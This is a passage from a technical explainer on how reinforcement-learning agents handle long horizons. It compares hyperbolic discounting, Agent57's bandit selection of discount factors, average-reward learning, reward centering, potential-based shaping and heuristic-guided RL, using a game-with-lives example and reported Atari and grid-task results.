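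Some researchers report much better results at low discount factors than earlier methods achieved. Such improvements help an agent follow a trail to a distant reward when there are no competing rewards nearby. But the objective stays the same, so in the lives model at γ = 0.99, a better learner would waste its spare lives more consistently.

### Learning several horizons at once

An agent can also learn separate value functions for several discount factors from the same experience. Fedus and colleagues used this to build hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *k* steps away has weight 1/(1 + κ*k*). The construction starts from an integral:

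$$\int_0^1 \gamma^{k}\,d\gamma = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

In words, averaging the exponential weight $\gamma^k$ evenly over all discount factors between 0 and 1 gives 1 for an immediate reward, 1/2 for a delay of one step, 1/3 for two steps, and so on. This is the hyperbolic curve with κ = 1. Other values of κ need an uneven average:

$$\int_0^1 w(\gamma)\,\gamma^k\,d\gamma = \frac{1}{1+\kappa k}, \qquad w(\gamma)=\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\gamma^{1/\kappa-1}$$

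A return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the same average turns exponentially discounted values into a hyperbolically discounted one:

$$q_{\text{hyp}}(s,a) = \int_0^1 w(\gamma)\,q_\gamma(s,a)\,d\gamma$$

Here $q_\gamma$ is the action value at discount factor γ, and all the values are for the same policy. Standard Q-learning can estimate each $q_\gamma$ because it satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation, which a hyperbolic value does not. In practice, the network learns a limited number of these values, which share most of its layers, and a weighted sum replaces the integral.

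Hyperbolic discounting corresponds to a game that could end after any step, with an unknown hazard rate drawn from an exponential distribution with mean κ. The longer play has lasted, the more likely the rate is to be low, so the weights fall more and more slowly. With κ = 0.01, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.09, compared with 0.00004 under exponential discounting with γ = 0.99. The agent therefore has more reason to avoid losing a life, but it may also keep putting off its plans, as the agent in Lamont and colleagues' simulation did.

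Fedus and colleagues first tested the method on a single choice between paths. Path number *i* is *i*² steps long and ends in a reward of *i*, and the agent may die on the way at a rate that changes from episode to episode. When the assumed distribution of rates was correct, the hyperbolic value estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for any single discount factor tested. The advantage nearly vanished when the true rates followed a different distribution (0.235 against 0.266). With the correct distribution, an agent with γ = 0.975 also chose the right path, even though it misjudged the paths' values. Those errors would matter only if it faced a different choice.

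Fedus and colleagues added hyperbolic discounting to a version of the Rainbow agent, which improved its score in 14 of 19 Atari games. Another agent that learned all the horizons but chose its actions with one ordinary γ did nearly as well. The gain therefore seems to come from learning several predictions at once, which gives the shared layers more to learn from, and not from acting on a longer or differently shaped horizon. The researchers capped the largest γ to avoid instability, so the method doesn't remove the difficulty of learning at values close to 1. It also combined poorly with prioritised replay, a technique that trains more often on surprising experiences, and lowered scores in four of ten games.

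### Letting the score choose γ

Once an agent has learned policies with several horizons, it can try each one and keep whichever earns the most points. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes an Atari agent that does this. The agent learns 32 policies with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999, which correspond to mean horizons from 6.7 seconds to 11 minutes. The policies also differ in how strongly the agent rewards itself for reaching unfamiliar situations.

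Before each episode, a bandit algorithm chooses one of the policies, favouring those that have scored highest but still trying the others. The agent learns with discounted values, but the bandit chooses among the horizons by the undiscounted game score, which is the designer's real goal. It uses only recent episodes because the policies keep changing as they learn.

Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. Skiing depended most on a long horizon. The player skis downhill through a series of gates, each missed gate adds five seconds to the final time, and the only reward comes at the end. A penalty one minute away has a weight of about 0.0001 at γ = 0.99 and 0.91 at γ = 0.9999.

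The bandit soon settled on a high γ for Skiing. In Hero it usually chose a low γ and a lot of exploration. In four other games, including Beam Rider, it started with short horizons and lengthened them during training. François-Lavet and colleagues' schedule does much the same, but at a pace set in advance.

To isolate the effect of choosing γ, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave an older agent, R2D2, a bandit that chose among policies differing only in their discount factors. The number of games above human level rose from 52 to 54, and the average score on ten particularly hard games, with each score capped at the human level, rose by nearly 20 percentage points. R2D2 with a fixed γ of 0.9999 also beat the human score in Skiing, but training became very unstable across the other games.

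Learning with a high γ is still hard when a bandit chooses γ. Agent57 passed the human level on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing, which is about 41 years of play. The researchers attribute this to the high variance of returns at a high γ. A bandit that chooses policies by their scores can also neglect a long-horizon policy that scores badly while it is still learning. Agent57 reduces this risk by having its data-gathering copies pick a policy at random half the time. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) keeps the same arrangement with 16 policies and reports that the bandit's settings mattered little.

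Agent57 keeps one horizon for a whole episode, although an agent might need a long horizon while it has lives to save and a short one in the middle of a fight. Samiei and colleagues let the mix of horizons depend on the state. Their agent learns a separate table of action values for each γ, and a small gating network weights the tables in every state. The agent acts on the weighted average. Training adjusts the weights so that this average predicts the undiscounted return more accurately from one step to the next.

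The agent was tested on three grid tasks in succession, for 4,000 episodes each: collecting items, reaching a goal while avoiding lava, and collecting small rewards and a large prize that disappears. The prize was worth 36 points and the small rewards 4 in total. In ten runs, the agent's return stayed between 36 and 40, close to that of the best single γ for each task. On the third task, it always got the large prize but often missed some of the small rewards.

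The gate didn't reliably find the best horizon. On the third task, five runs gave more weight to discount factors that did poorly on their own, although these runs still collected the large prize. The weights may have been poor because the gate learns from prediction errors, whereas Agent57's bandit learns from the score. The researchers also reset the exploration rate and learning rate at every change of task, so the agent did not have to detect the change. These are small tasks, and nobody knows yet whether the method works with neural networks.

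### Dropping the discount

A more radical option is to remove γ from the objective. Average-reward learning maximises the reward per step in the long run, $\bar r(\pi)$, and values a state by how much more or less than this average the agent can expect to collect from there. The Bellman equation becomes

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,R_{t+1}-\bar r(\pi)+v_\pi(S_{t+1}) \;\big|\; S_t=s\,\big]$$

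Rewards above and below the average cancel out over time, so in most endless tasks the values stay finite without a discount. The agent estimates the average along with the values. The equation for the values determines them only up to a constant, since adding 5 to all of them still satisfies it. *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes a version of Q-learning with a second estimator that learns this constant so that the program can subtract it.

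The average-reward objective suits tasks that never end, but it can fail badly in a game with lives. If the lives model starts a new game as soon as the last life is lost, dying carries no penalty and risky play earns a higher average reward than safe play. Safe play is better only if each restart takes more than about 188 steps, or 12.5 seconds. An agent trained to maximize average reward could therefore be more reckless than one with γ = 0.99, even though it gives full weight to distant rewards.

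*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the discount but subtracts the average reward from every reward. This removes the large amount shared by all the values, which grows as γ nears 1. The paper's example is a loop of three states in which one of the three moves earns 3 points, so the average is 1 point per step. The table gives each state's value before and after centering.

| γ | Ordinary values | Centered values |
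|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.99 multiplies the ordinary values by 16 or more but hardly changes the centered ones. This should make it easier to change γ during training, because the network would not have to relearn all its values each time.

A running average of the observed rewards works well if the agent is evaluating the policy it follows. Q-learning estimates the value of the best actions, but the agent also makes random exploratory moves, which can make the average inaccurate. An error of 0.01 in the average shifts every value by 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.999. Naik and colleagues reduce this error by updating the average from the value function's prediction errors instead of the raw rewards.

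One test of centered Q-learning used a queueing task from Sutton and Barto's textbook. Customers who pay different amounts ask for one of a limited number of servers, and the agent can turn away a low-paying customer to keep a server free for a better one. Averaged over 50 runs, centering improved performance at common discount factors. It helped more as γ approached 1, and performance did not drop at the highest values. On simulated robot tasks, Wan and colleagues found average gains from centering of 9% to 158%, depending on the algorithm.

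In a game that can end, however, centering may change the best policy. If the program subtracts 1 point per step in the lives model, safe play earns 0 a step and risky play earns 1. The end of the game is also worth 0, so dying is no worse than playing safely, and the agent takes risks even on its last life. A designer who wants the highest total in a ten-minute match should not apply centering without correcting for this effect.

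### Bringing the future nearer

The remaining methods leave the long-term goal alone and give the agent earlier information about it. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, such as 100 points for each life left. The program then adds $\gamma\Phi(S_{t+1})-\Phi(S_t)$ to the reward on every step. Unlike points for damage, this addition never changes which policy is best. To see why, add up the shaped rewards over the *T* steps left in the game:

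$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\big[R_{t+k+1}+\gamma\Phi(S_{t+k+1})-\Phi(S_{t+k})\big] = G_t-\Phi(S_t)+\gamma^T\Phi(S_{t+T})$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so these terms cancel. The last term is zero if the designer gives every terminal state a potential of zero. That leaves the ordinary return minus Φ($S_t$), and Φ($S_t$) depends only on the state the agent is already in. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

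This guarantee also means that potential-based shaping can't fix recklessness caused by γ. Suppose an agent has γ = 0.99, two lives and a potential of 100 points per life. Keeping both lives adds 0.99 × 200 − 200 = −2 points on every step. Losing one adds 0.99 × 100 − 200 = −101 points on that step, but only −1 on each step afterwards. If the agent loses no more lives after that, the shaping rewards have a discounted total of −200 in both cases, so the shaped agent wastes its spare lives just as the original one does.

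Deterring risky play requires a reward that does not follow the formula and changes the objective. In the lives model, a flat penalty of 56 points for each lost life means the extra risk lowers the expected reward by 0.018 × 56 = 1.008 points a step. This is more than the one point the risk earns, so the agent plays safely at any γ. But the designer has to choose the penalty by hand, and too large a penalty would stop the agent from giving up a life when that is the best move.

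Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out another limit of potential-based shaping. Even if the potential is a perfect guide to the future, the learning algorithm still works with the original γ and doesn't know that it could look only a step ahead. They therefore shorten the horizon and fill the gap with an estimate of what lies beyond it. Their method starts from a heuristic *h*(*s*), a guess at the long-term value of each state, which can come from recorded play or a designer's knowledge. With a mixing coefficient *m* between 0 and 1, the learner uses

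$$\tilde r = R_{t+1} + (1-m)\,\gamma\,h(S_{t+1}), \qquad \tilde\gamma = m\gamma$$

If *h* equals the true best value $v_*$, the next state contributes $(1-m)\gamma v_* + m\gamma v_* = \gamma v_*$, as in the original Bellman equation. The best policy is then the same for any *m*, however short the learner's horizon. If *h* = 0, the method is ordinary training with a lower discount factor.

In the lives model without discounting, each life is worth 500 points. A designer who knew this could set *h* to 500 times the number of lives and *m* to 0.99. The learner would use a discount factor of 0.99 and receive an extra 5 points a step for each life it still has. With three lives, safe play is worth 1,500 points and a single risky step lowers this to 1,492, so the agent protects every life even though its discount has a half-life of 4.6 seconds. Potential-based shaping with the same numbers would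 not have this effect at γ = 0.99, because its objective still uses the original discount.

A designer rarely has such an accurate heuristic. Cheng and colleagues therefore start with a small *m* and raise it towards 1 as the agent gains experience, which lengthens the horizon and phases out the heuristic. They show how a small *m* can fail on a chain of ten states where the best policy at γ = 0.9 is always to move right. With *m* = 0.5 and no heuristic, the learner became short-sighted. It still failed at *m* = 0.5 when the heuristic was the value function of this short-sighted policy. The value function of a player moving at random worked because it rose and fell along the chain in the same way as the true values, even though random play scored worse than the short-sighted policy from the starting state.

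A heuristic learned from reckless players could thus make an agent reckless until *m* is close to 1, when the agent again has to learn over the full horizon. Cheng and colleagues report that their method sped up several algorithms on simulated robots and on games with randomly generated levels.

### Total scores and saved resources

None of the Atari experiments described here measured how freely the agents used up lives or ammunition. François-Lavet and colleagues, Fedus and colleagues, *Observe and Look Further* and *Agent57* all compare game scores, which can rise because an agent aims better or because it conserves more. Skiing tests whether an agent avoids mistakes that lower its score much later, but the game gives it nothing to conserve. Similarly, in Samiei and colleagues' third task, the agent has to put off small rewards for a larger one but doesn't use anything up.

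The queueing task comes closest, because a server given to one customer is not available to the next. Centering improved the average reward there, and an agent can raise that average by keeping servers for customers who pay more. But servers become free again, like abilities with a cooldown in Dota 2, whereas a lost life or a fired shell is usually gone for good. For shaping, life penalties and heuristic guidance, the results about lives given here were calculated in the lives model, not measured in trained agents.
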